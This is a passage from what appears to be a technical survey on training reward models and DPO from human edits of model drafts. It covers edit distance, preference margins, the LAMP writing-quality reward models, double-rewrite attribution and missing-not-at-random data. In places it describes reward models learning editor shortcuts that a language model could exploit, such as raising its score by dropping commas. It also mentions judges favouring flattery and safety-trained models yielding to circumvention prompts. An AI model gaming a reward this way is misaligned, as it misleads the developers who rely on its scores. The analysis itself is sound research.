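The closest successor to RLMEC comes from He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*. One model both answers problems and revises its answers, so the method needs neither a stronger editor nor a reference solution, only a check of whether the final answer is correct. The model first trains on 6,000 of its own successful revisions. A frozen copy then acts as the reviser. It sees a complete draft $y$ and a phrase $P_r$ that indicates whether the draft was correct, and predicts each next word. The model that writes the drafts learns to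 match these predictions by minimising

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{reviser}}(\cdot \mid x, y, P_r, y_{<t})\big)$$

The reviser gives a probability to every possible next word, so several good repairs can each get some of the reward. A diff would reward only the repair the editor wrote.

Average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming tests rose from 49.8 to 60.3 per cent for Qwen3 4B and from 41.1 to 51.5 per cent for Olmo 3 7B. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives each whole answer one reward, reached 53.1 and 44.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, training on complete revisions. The word-level stage added 2.7 and 1.2 points and roughly halved the length of the answers.

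*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) locates mistakes by having a model predict the same response twice, with and without the information used to check it. In one example, a database query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist, while the reference query uses "phone". Words whose predictions change a lot when the model sees the reference get most of the reward or penalty. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) similarly compares predictions with and without a grading rubric, and adds the change in each word's log-probability to the reward for the whole answer.

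Rewards based on such comparisons can work very badly. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested five ways of rewarding words by how a model's predictions change when it has extra information. The resulting models scored between 24.2 and 33.9 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while a model trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct final answers scored 64.2 per cent.

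In a separate analysis, the tenth of words where the model was least certain what to write next accounted for 57 to 71 per cent of the total size of the word-level signals. Models are often uncertain when there are several good ways to continue, so much of the signal may concern harmless choices of wording. The quality of the reviser may matter too. Before He and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to revise, a second attempt improved its accuracy by only 1.1 points, even when it was told whether the first attempt was correct. After that training, the improvement was 5.0 points.

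## Whether the size and kind of an edit show how strong the preference is

The DPO label is the same whether an editor moved a comma or rewrote a dangerous answer, so the loss contains no measure of how strongly the editor preferred the revision. A diff shows which words the editor changed and how many, and the number of changed words might seem to indicate that strength.

### The draft, the gain and the work

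The size of an edit could reflect how bad the draft was, how much better the revision is, or how much work the editor did. Let $s(y)$ be the quality of the draft $y$, and $s(y')$ the quality of the revision $y'$. A bad draft has a low $s(y)$, and the gain is $s(y') - s(y)$. The editor's work is separate from both and could be measured in minutes or changed words. In the Bradley-Terry model, the strength of the preference is the gain.

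In the crust example, the draft is mostly right, and the editor corrects the answer by typing one word. The diff would be the same whether the editor spent ten minutes or two seconds looking up the figures. A hurried user may fix only one typo in a terrible email, and a perfectionist may spend an hour polishing a good one.

Misra and colleagues try to minimize edit distance, which suits their goal of saving users work. But edit distance measures a user's preference only if saving work is all the user cares about.

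Sometimes the decision to edit is more informative than the size of the edit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected examples of the model using tools such as search engines. Annotators chose between two messages and edited one only if both had major problems. Even an edit that changes a single digit therefore indicates that the original message had major problems.

### How strength would enter the loss

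*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses a small calculation to show that the plain loss ignores how much better the preferred solution is. In one pair, the better solution's reward is 10 points higher, and the model gives the two solutions almost equal probabilities. In a second pair, the better solution's reward is only 0.01 points higher, but the model strongly favours the worse one. The predicted probability of the correct ranking is about 0.50 in the first pair and 0.08 in the second. The gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus this probability, so the second pair gets a weight of 0.92 and the first gets 0.50.

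One remedy is a margin. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model trained with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

where $m$ depends on how much better the annotator rated the chosen response. In the larger of two versions, $m$ is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. If the reward gap is already 1, the plain loss pushes to widen it with a strength of 0.27. With $m = 3$ the strength is 0.88.

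The table shows how often the reward model ranked held-out pairs correctly, in per cent, grouped by the annotators' rating.

| Largest margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Near-ties | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin helped most where the preference was strong, but the overall gain was at most half a point. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which could disturb the reinforcement learning that uses them. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as the data grew, and Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that several losses that enlarge the gap brought no improvement over the plain one. However, *Towards Understanding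 the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports better accuracy with a margin that adapts to the reward model's confidence.

*Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (2024) multiplies the reward gap by a weight instead of subtracting a margin. The weight makes the model learn the pair quickly, whereas a margin trains it toward a wider gap. A weight of 3 triples the push at a gap of zero, from 0.5 to 1.5, but at a gap of 1 the push is only 0.14, less than in the plain loss.

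A developer could also subtract a margin in the DPO loss, but meeting it on a small edit takes a large change in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach 10 before the loss falls to 0.693, its starting value without a margin. In the short crust example, "aluminium" would have to become about 11,000 times as probable as "iron". The margin could also worsen likelihood displacement.

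The strength of a preference can also help a developer decide which pairs to use. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained with DPO on pairs from different points in the range of scores. When Llama 3 8B Instruct learned from chosen answers two standard deviations above the mean and rejected answers one standard deviation above it, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 34.6 per cent. The win rate rose to 48.2 per cent when the rejected answers were two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing the best of the 200 answers with the worst gave the widest gap but a lower win rate of 43.1 per cent.

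These were gaps in reward between separate answers. A developer with a log of edits has only the edit distance, and could use it to set margins or filter pairs only if larger edits generally improved the response more.

### What professional writers changed

The most detailed evidence comes from LAMP, a collection of edits that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) present in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* and that others have since used to train reward models. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each of a set of published paragraphs, mostly literary fiction from *The New Yorker*, into a writing request. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about a third of the 1,057 requests, with paragraphs averaging 205 words.

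In a pilot study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven categories: cliché, redundant exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, missing detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers formally trained in creative writing then edited all 1,057 paragraphs. For each change, they selected a passage, rewrote or deleted it, and picked a category. They made 8,035 edits and needed a category outside the seven only ten times.

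After editing a paragraph, the writer scored the original and the revision from 1 to 10. Writers used the scale differently (one writer's median score for the originals was 7, another's was 2), so the researchers adjusted the scores for each writer's average and spread.

Worse paragraphs drew more editing, but the correlation between the original's score and edit distance in characters was −0.31, so the score accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variance in edit distance. Professional editors made an average of 10.2 edits to paragraphs rated 2 and 2.4 to those rated 10, so they found something to change even in the best drafts. These averages make the relationship look stronger because they hide how much paragraphs with the same score differed.

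The true relationship could be weaker or stronger than −0.31. Writers who have just made ten changes to a paragraph may score the original lower for that reason, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is. But the researchers adjusted the scores for each writer's habits without doing the same for the amount of editing, so differences in how much people edit probably hide part of the connection.

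In any case, the correlation concerns the quality of the draft and says nothing direct about the gain. If $D$ is the edit distance, $I$ the initial score and $F$ the final score, then

$$\text{cov}(D,\, F - I) = \text{cov}(D, F) - \text{cov}(D, I)$$

In the LAMP data, $\text{cov}(D, I)$ is negative, which by itself would make larger edits go with larger gains. But bad drafts may be hard to fix, and if heavily edited paragraphs also end up with lower final scores, $\text{cov}(D, F)$ is negative too and could cancel the effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected final scores, but the correlation they report uses only the initial ones.

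### Some kinds of edit say more than others

Better paragraphs needed fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording. Writers cut redundant exposition and supplied missing detail about as often in good paragraphs as in bad ones, so these edits are a weak indicator of how good the draft was.

Edit distance gives the most weight to the less informative kinds of edit. Fixing missing detail usually means adding text, and fixing redundant exposition often means deleting whole clauses. Awkward wording, the most common category with 28 per cent of edits, may need only one new word. One writer changed the "sound" of sirens to their "music", a distance of five characters. Another cut the redundant clause "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", a distance of 58 characters.

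Counting edits by category would avoid this, but the categories are uncertain too. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they selected was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It dropped to 0.23 when the category also had to match. All three objected to the riddle clause. Two called it a cliché, and one of them replaced it with a plain statement that the numbers stared back, while the other gave it a new image. The third called it redundant exposition and deleted it.

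The three also differed in how much they edited, averaging 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. If the margin were based on the number of edits, the first writer's preferences on identical drafts would count as about 50 per cent stronger than the others'. Dividing by each editor's average would help, but a developer needs many edits from each person to estimate that average.

### What other writers thought of the revisions

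Chakrabarty and colleagues then checked the direction of the preference. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the original, a writer's revision, and a revision by the model that had written the original. They didn't know which version was which. Three of them judged each of the 200 paragraphs, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before.

The writers' revisions had an average rank of about 1.5, the models' revisions 2.0 and the originals 2.5. The writer's version came first 65 per cent of the time, and the original came last 60 per cent of the time. Agreement between judges was moderate (0.505, where 1 is perfect). So when a pair has a professional's revision as the chosen response, the label will usually be right. The researchers didn't test whether heavily edited paragraphs beat their originals more often than lightly edited ones, which would be the most direct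 check on whether the size of an edit shows how strong the preference is.

The models' revisions show that the form of an edit is a poor guide to how much it improves the text. About 65 per cent of the models' edits were replacements, 25 per cent deletions and 10 per cent insertions, compared with 74, 18 and 8 per cent for the writers. Despite this similar mix, the judges clearly preferred the writers' versions. For half of the paragraphs, the model was given the passages that a writer had marked as faulty, but its average rank was 1.99 both with and without them. The writers' advantage therefore seems to come from what they wrote in place of the faulty passages.

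Models were good at simplifying purple prose and bad at supplying missing detail. When one model added detail to a piece of food writing, it described a golden crust that "cradles a sea of silky custard". A developer who measured preference strength by edit distance would give this long insertion a large margin, even though the professionals kept cutting this kind of writing.

### Large edits that change little

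If an editor rewrites the crust draft as "Oxygen, silicon, and iron are the three most abundant elements", the change takes ten word edits, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and the answer is still wrong. Replacing "iron" with "aluminium" instead takes one edit and corrects the answer. A margin proportional to edit distance would be ten times as large for the rewording as for the correction.

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses new texts instead of edits. GPT-4o summarised an encyclopedia article on hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a single short sentence. The edit distance between the two haikus was 17, but the distance from one of them to the sentence was only 16, even though the sentence ignores the request for a haiku. When a model judged each text against the preference for a haiku, both haikus got the highest mark and the sentence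 got the lowest.

A difference of one edit is weak evidence, but Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tested the measures on Gao and colleagues' summaries and emails. They gave agents every subset of a simulated user's preferences and checked whether agents with more complete preferences wrote texts that scored better. The correlation was −0.44 for edit distance, where −1 would be ideal, and 0.58 for a model that judged the text against each preference separately. When the simulated user wrote a new text instead of editing the agent's, the correlation for edit distance weakened to −0.17, while the judge's barely changed, at 0.56.

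So edit distance is more informative when someone has edited the draft than when it compares two separately written texts. The judge also had the advantage of having access to the user's true preferences, which a developer with only a log of edits would have to infer.

### Better measures of work

For the editor's work, there is a better measure than Levenshtein distance, which counts a moved paragraph twice. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, use a compression algorithm that splits a text into phrases, each of them the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier. If $LZ$ is the number of phrases, the distance from draft to revision is

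$$d(y \rightarrow y') = LZ(y \mid y') - LZ(y)$$

where $y \mid y'$ is the draft followed by the revision. Text copied from the draft adds few phrases, however long it is. If we count in words and ignore the marker between the texts, the reordered crust sentence adds three phrases, because it consists of three pieces of the draft. The corrected sentence adds two, the copied opening and the new word "aluminium".

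Researchers tested how well compression distance and Levenshtein distance track editing time, using 200 answers to French accounting questions. Four experts each corrected every answer with a reference answer in front of them, which gave 800 timed edits. The correlation with editing time was 0.71 for compression distance and 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. The experts could paste from the reference answer, and when the researchers added its text to the draft before measuring, the correlation rose to 0.81 for compression distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

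The advantage seems to come from copying and moving text. On an older set of corrected translations, made with a tool that didn't directly support moving blocks, the two measures did about equally well. Even a good measure of editing time doesn't measure preference. In the crust example, the compression distance brings the two edits much closer together but still ranks the useless reordering above the correction.

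### Judging the two versions

To measure how much an edit improved a response, someone has to judge both the draft and the revision. For choice pairs with a score for each response, the reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses the difference between the scores as the margin, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Datasets that contain only rankings get a margin of zero. The before-and-after scores in LAMP would fit this scheme, but the writers graded their own revisions, so scores from other people would be safer. Llama 3's preference ratings would not fit it, because they don't cover the edited responses.

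Results with margins are mixed, so it may be more useful to discard pairs in which the revision is no better than the original. Jin and colleagues' gains almost disappeared without such filters.

*DCRM* scores a preference pair by dividing the difference in reward by the sum of the edit distance and the difference in log-probability. This is based on the hypothesis that training works best when useful differences make up a large share of all differences. If two edits bring the same gain in reward, the shorter one scores higher, all else equal, which is the opposite of treating a long edit as a strong preference.

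Research on grammar correction has tested scoring the corrected text against comparing edits. ERRANT, a standard tool, extracts the edits from a correction and checks how well they match those in a reference correction. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a reward model to score a corrected sentence given the original. They trained it on 2,400 pairs, including minimal corrections and freer rewrites, and kept only pairs on which three model judges agreed.

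When people compared a free rewrite with a more conventional correction, the reward model matched their preference 73.3 per cent of the time and ERRANT 39.8 per cent. When both options were conventional corrections, the figures were 60.4 and 53.8 per cent. ERRANT measures overlap with a reference, not the amount of editing, so these results are only indirect evidence about edit distance. But they show how a metric that compares edits can give a good rewrite a low score because it changes more than the reference did.

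Judging small edits remains difficult. Including free rewrites in the training data made the reward model about 2 points more accurate when it compared rewrites with conventional corrections, but 2.3 to 3.7 points less accurate when it compared two conventional corrections. A developer who wants to score pairs that differ by a few words should therefore test the scoring model on such pairs.

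## Reward models trained on edits, and the traces editors leave

A log of edits provides training pairs for a reward model, since each revision should score higher than its draft. Because only the chosen response in each pair has been edited, the model can rank the pairs correctly by recognising the editor's habits, such as a typical change in length or signs of human writing, without learning what makes a response better.

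### How an editor's habit becomes a shortcut

Suppose the editor who corrects the crust sentence also removes the comma before "and" from every list. The revision then ends "oxygen, silicon and aluminium". A reward model could learn from this pair that aluminium is correct, or that lists are better without the comma. The comma rule is much easier to learn, and it works on every list this editor has revised.

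A small model shows what happens in training. Let the reward be

$$r(x,y) = a\,q(x,y) + b\,e(y)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the response, $e$ is 1 if the response shows the editor's habits and 0 if it doesn't, and training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$. With $\Delta q$ for the gain in quality from draft to revision, the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b)$$

Raising $b$ lowers this loss on every pair, even one in which the edit made the response worse. The gradient on both weights is proportional to $1 - \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b)$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the reward gap, $a\,\Delta q + b$, reaches 3. If $b$ accounts for most of that gap, the reward model has almost stopped learning about quality, and a language model trained on this reward can raise its score by dropping commas.

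Real editors leave more substantial traces. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced annotators edited 2,187 responses from ten models. Their edits shortened the average response from 216 tokens to 184, and the average answer to an open question from 186 to 128. In a survey, the editors said they looked for odd openings, repetition and complicated passive constructions. Removing these probably improves most responses, but a reward model that has only learned to prefer short answers without an opening phrase will miss factual errors.

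The clearest evidence of harm comes from pairs with much stronger traces. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO on 10,000 prompts to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the two groups. But the trained models often gave harmful answers to prompts designed to get around their training. They resisted these prompts best when both responses came from the model itself and a reward model chose between them. The source of the pairs made little difference on general benchmarks.

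The shortcut may not explain the whole result, because GPT-4o's answers were new texts rather than edits and were further from what the models would write themselves. The shortcut could also explain part of the large rise in reward-model accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported after training on edited data.

### The Writing Quality Reward Models

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used the LAMP edits described in the previous section to train Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM). The data were 1,000 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's revision. In pairwise training, the model sees both paragraphs and predicts which is better. Each pair appears in both orders, so the model can't rely on position. In scalar training, the model sees one paragraph and predicts the writer's score for it, from 1 to 10. The best version combined both kinds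 of training, with 4,000 examples in total, and used ModernBERT-Large, a relatively small model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their reward models on a benchmark of 4,729 judgments that they assembled from five datasets. The best WQRM averaged 74.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4o scored 40.9 per cent without examples and 54.3 with five, while OpenAI's o1 scored 51.7 and the newer o3 scored 64.3. They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, by counting the paragraph it rated less likely to be machine-written as its choice of the better one.

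The detector does not assess quality, so it is a useful comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on each part of the benchmark.

| Dataset | Who wrote the two texts | Basis of the label | WQRM | Detector | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | Authorship | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | Half human and AI, half both AI | Experts | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
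| LAMP test set | AI drafts, with human or AI edits | Experts | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | Both human | Authorship | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | Both AI | Crowd | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

### What the parts of the benchmark show

The reward model's near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror is no evidence that it can judge writing. The dataset pairs paragraphs by celebrated authors with machine-written versions of the same content, and the author's paragraph counts as better by definition. A model can therefore score perfectly just by recognising machine-written text, as the detector did. GPT-4o scored 7.5 per cent, far below chance, which means it nearly always preferred the machine-written paragraphs, some of which it had written.

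The overall score gives each dataset equal weight, so Synthetic Mirror raises it considerably. Without that dataset, the averages are 67.9 per cent for the reward model, 63.5 for o3 and 56.2 for the detector.

Style Mimic is a better test because people wrote both texts in each pair. Students in creative writing programmes imitated paragraphs by award-winning authors, and the author's original counts as better. The detector did no better than chance, while the best WQRM chose the original 67.3 per cent of the time. Over 150 different pairs, that is clearly above chance, so this model had learned something besides how to distinguish human writing from machine writing. But o1, o3 and GPT-4o with five examples did about equally well without training on edits, perhaps because they recognised some of the famous passages.

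Other models trained on the same edits did much worse. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained seven versions of Llama 3.1 70B, six of which scored between 88 and 100 per cent on Synthetic Mirror but only 36 to 54 per cent on Style Mimic. One would expect this pattern from models that had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

There is little evidence that the best WQRM can judge between two machine-written texts. It scored 51.0 per cent on LM Arena, although those labels come from ordinary users and no model scored well on them. Art or Artifice has expert labels for sets of four stories, one from *The New Yorker* and three by models. Half of the pairs include the human story (the paper says a quarter, but it is three of the six possible pairs in each set). If the reward model got all of those right, it got about 61 per cent of the machine-only pairs right. There are only 36 machine-only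 pairs, too few to distinguish this result from guessing.

The LAMP test set is closest to the training data. Its labels come from the rankings described in the previous section. The average ranks imply that a rule based only on who edited each version, with the writer's revision always first, the model's second and the original last, would agree with an individual judge on roughly 67 to 75 per cent of pairs. The reward model's 72.6 per cent is in this range, so it could have come entirely from recognising the writers' edits.

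The detector's 56.5 per cent on this dataset doesn't rule that out. Artemova and colleagues found that expert edits often let machine-written text escape detectors, which look for signs of machine writing in general. This reward model, however, was trained on 1,000 labelled examples of how these particular writers edit.

### Do writers agree with the reward model?

A separate study tested the reward model by using it to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The same two models, fine-tuned on the LAMP edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers, three per set, ranked the draft, the revision with the highest WQRM score and a randomly chosen revision.

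The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by less than half a point, an individual writer agreed with the model only 55 per cent of the time. When the difference exceeded three points, agreement rose to 80 per cent.

People ranked the highest-scoring revision 1.58 on average, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. This is the best evidence that the scores measure quality, because models wrote all the texts and people judged them directly. The same fine-tuned model produced both revisions of each draft, so the reward model can't have scored one higher just because it had been edited.

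The reward model could still have favoured the revision with more editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid the writers' edits in the LAMP test set and reapplied them one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the training data contained no partly edited paragraphs. They interpret this as sensitivity to small improvements, but a model that detects human editing would also give higher scores as edits were added. Comparing two revisions with the same number of edits would help separate these explanations.

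In an outside test, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found a weaker connection between WQRM scores and quality. Lower scores correlated with more problems marked in the text, at 0.48 for news articles but only 0.19 for a second dataset. The scores were also weakly correlated with whether annotators called a text "slop" (0.25 and 0.15).

Chakrabarty and colleagues later retrained the model to compare language models with human writers. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on who wrote each paragraph, not on anyone's judgment of it. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models medians of 4.8 to 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. Award-winning authors may well write better, but training on scores based on authorship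 would produce the same gap.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

Controlled edits can show what a reward model rewards. To test whether it penalizes a wrong fact, for example, one could ask an editor to change only that fact and then compare the scores. But editors rarely change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrected typing errors while rewriting, even when told to change nothing else.

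Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that turns some attribute on ($w = 1$) or off ($w = 0$), and let $R$ be the reward. For a response that has the attribute, the obvious estimate of its effect is

$$R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

This compares an untouched text with a rewritten one, so the difference includes everything else the editor changed. RATE instead uses

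$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

In the crust example, the original ends "silicon, and aluminium". An editor that drops the comma before "and" writes "silicon and iron" when asked to make the sentence wrong, and "silicon and aluminium" when asked to make it right again. The two rewrites have the same punctuation, so comparing them isolates the effect of the fact.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. If the original is compared with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the reward by two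 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more errors, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

The proof that the method works requires two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, so an editor who corrects spelling only when making a review more positive would bias the result. The changes must also add to the reward independently of the attribute. If a reward model penalises typing errors more heavily in negative reviews, the method can't separate the two effects.

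In real reward models, length seemed to have a much larger effect when Reber and colleagues simply compared long responses with short ones than when they used double rewrites. Part of what people call length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short responses. Double rewriting is also cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

### What controlled rewrites found

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test how four reward models score five features common in machine-written text: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs in which one response had more of it, and three people judged each pair. The reward models' rankings differed from the majority judgment in 39.4 per cent of pairs on average, and in more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The difference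 was smallest for lists, because people also preferred responses with more of them.

They also tested three general models as judges. The models chose the more flattering response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Small imbalances in the training data may be partly responsible. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one had a list, they chose that one 65.5 per cent of the time. If imbalances of this size can bias a reward model, a trace that appears in every chosen response is a much greater risk.

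Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem with more edited data. They took pairs in which neither response had the habit, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. It rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, where the training overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

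The fix could introduce a new trace, because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response in each new pair. A reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's rewriting in general. That penalty wouldn't have helped in the test, where GPT-4o had rewritten both responses, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement there. For the same reason, the test wouldn't detect it.

### Models that favour their own drafts

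General models used as judges can have the opposite bias to a reward model trained on human edits. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as money, family and politics. At each turn, they wrote the reply they would have liked, and could draw on two replies from the chatbot. Of 11 newer models tested on these conversations, only Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the human-edited replies, and only slightly. The other ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, favoured their own drafts.

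This doesn't prove that the ten models were wrong, because the participants compared their own reply only with the original chatbot's replies and never saw the newer models' drafts. In more than half of the conversations, the original chatbot was GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, so some of the new drafts may have been better. The paper also gives little detail on how it measured the preference. Still, a developer who asks a model to check human edits of its own drafts should expect it to reject some good edits.

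### Checks that use the same editor

A developer can test for the shortcut by asking the editor for changes that shouldn't raise the score, such as neutral edits that reorder a sentence or remove the comma but leave "iron" in place. People should first confirm that the edited versions are no better. A reward model that isn't influenced by the editor's habits should then score the edited version higher about half the time. With 100 neutral edits, such a model would favour the edited version between 40 and 60 times in about 95 per cent of tests, so a count of 75 would be a clear warning.

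A harder test is to have the editor add a mistake to a correct response, such as changing "aluminium" to "iron", along with the usual changes to style. The reward model should score the original higher, but a model that has learned to recognise the editor will score the version with the mistake higher. The person or model that edited the training pairs has to make these edits too, because a different editor would leave different traces.

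Damaged versions are also useful in training. If they make up half the pairs, the editor's habits appear in the rejected response as often as in the chosen one. In the small model above, raising $b$ then lowers the loss on half the pairs and raises it on the other half, so the reward model has to use quality to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. The good and bad edits in *HelpSteer3* offer a similar contrast, since human editors wrote both.

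A developer can also test how well surface features alone predict which response is preferred, by training a linear classifier on length, punctuation and common words and comparing its accuracy with the reward model's on held-out pairs. If the two are almost equally accurate, the reward model's accuracy is weak evidence that it measures quality. A close match doesn't prove that the reward model relies on a shortcut, because a good editor may fix the same obvious fault in every response.

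Held-out pairs should come from editors who contributed nothing to the training data. Otherwise the reward model can do well by recognizing individual editors' habits. It could still rely on habits that most editors share, such as shortening, but the neutral edits can test for that.

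## What is lost when only disliked outputs are edited

An edited pair exists only if someone changed the draft. People mostly change drafts they dislike, so the drafts they like produce no pairs, and the preference data contain nothing about what made those drafts good. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether an observation is missing depends on what it would have measured.

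### What an unedited draft means

When a user asks a writing assistant for an email and makes no edits, the edit log doesn't show why. The user may have thought the draft was fine and sent it, found the greeting too stiff but not stiff enough to be worth fixing, or changed plans and never read the draft. An empty edit is easier to interpret in the experiments by Misra and colleagues, because the simulated users' preferences were known.

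Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study the opposite kind of log, which records when people copy a response but not when they dislike one. In their model, a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act. The same reasoning works for edits. Let $d$ be the probability that a user dislikes a draft, and $a$ the probability that a user who dislikes a draft edits it. Then

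$$p(\text{disliked} \mid \text{unedited}) = \frac{d\,(1-a)}{1-da}$$

A log of edits shows which drafts users changed, but not how many of the others they disliked. If users dislike 30 per cent of drafts and edit half of those, they edit 15 per cent of all drafts and dislike about 18 per cent of the drafts they leave alone. If they dislike 60 per cent and edit a quarter of those, they also edit 15 per cent of all drafts, but dislike more than half of the drafts they leave alone. A developer needs other evidence, such as whether the user sent the email, to distinguish these cases.

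### A thousand bullet lists

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts, always with a bullet list. A list suits 700 of the prompts, such as requests for things to pack for a trip, but not the other 300, such as requests for letters of condolence. Editors rewrite only those 300 responses as prose. This produces 300 preference pairs, all with prose as the chosen response.

Suppose a reward model adds $b$ to the score of any response with a list. If we ignore all other differences, its loss on each pair is $-\log \sigma(-b)$, which keeps falling as $b$ becomes more negative. If people had compared a list with prose for all 1,000 prompts, the list would have won 700 times, and the loss would be lowest at $b = \log(700/300) \approx 0.85$. So editing only disliked outputs trains the model to penalize lists without limit, even though people moderately prefer them, and collecting more edits of the same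 kind wouldn't help.

DPO has the same problem. Suppose the model initially writes a list 99 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, dividing the odds of a list against prose by about 150 reduces the loss on each pair from 0.693 to 0.474. If this change carried over in full to the 700 other prompts, the model would write lists for only 40 per cent of them.

Asking editors to revise all 1,000 drafts wouldn't fix this. In the 700 good drafts they might correct a fact or shorten a sentence, but they would keep the list. Both responses in each pair would then contain a list, so $b$ would cancel out of the loss. Because the draft is always the rejected response in an edited pair, training on these pairs can penalize a feature that every draft has but can never reward it.

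Real models vary their format more than this. If the model sometimes writes prose where a list would be better, editors will add lists, and those pairs will train the model toward lists rather than away from them. The bias is therefore worst for habits that appear in nearly every draft.

### What the model can learn from the prompts

A reward model also reads the prompt, so it could learn a narrower rule, for example that lists are worse in letters of condolence. Let the score for a list be $b + cs$, where $s$ is 1 if the prompt suits a list and 0 if it doesn't. In the 300 pairs $s$ is always 0, so $c$ has no effect on the loss, and the narrower rule fits the data exactly as well as the rule that lists are always worse.

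Which rule the model learns depends on what it knew beforehand. If it already represents letters and packing lists very differently, training on one may hardly affect the other. The model is also more likely to learn the right rule if the preferred response is a list in even a few pairs, because a broad rule against lists gets those pairs wrong.

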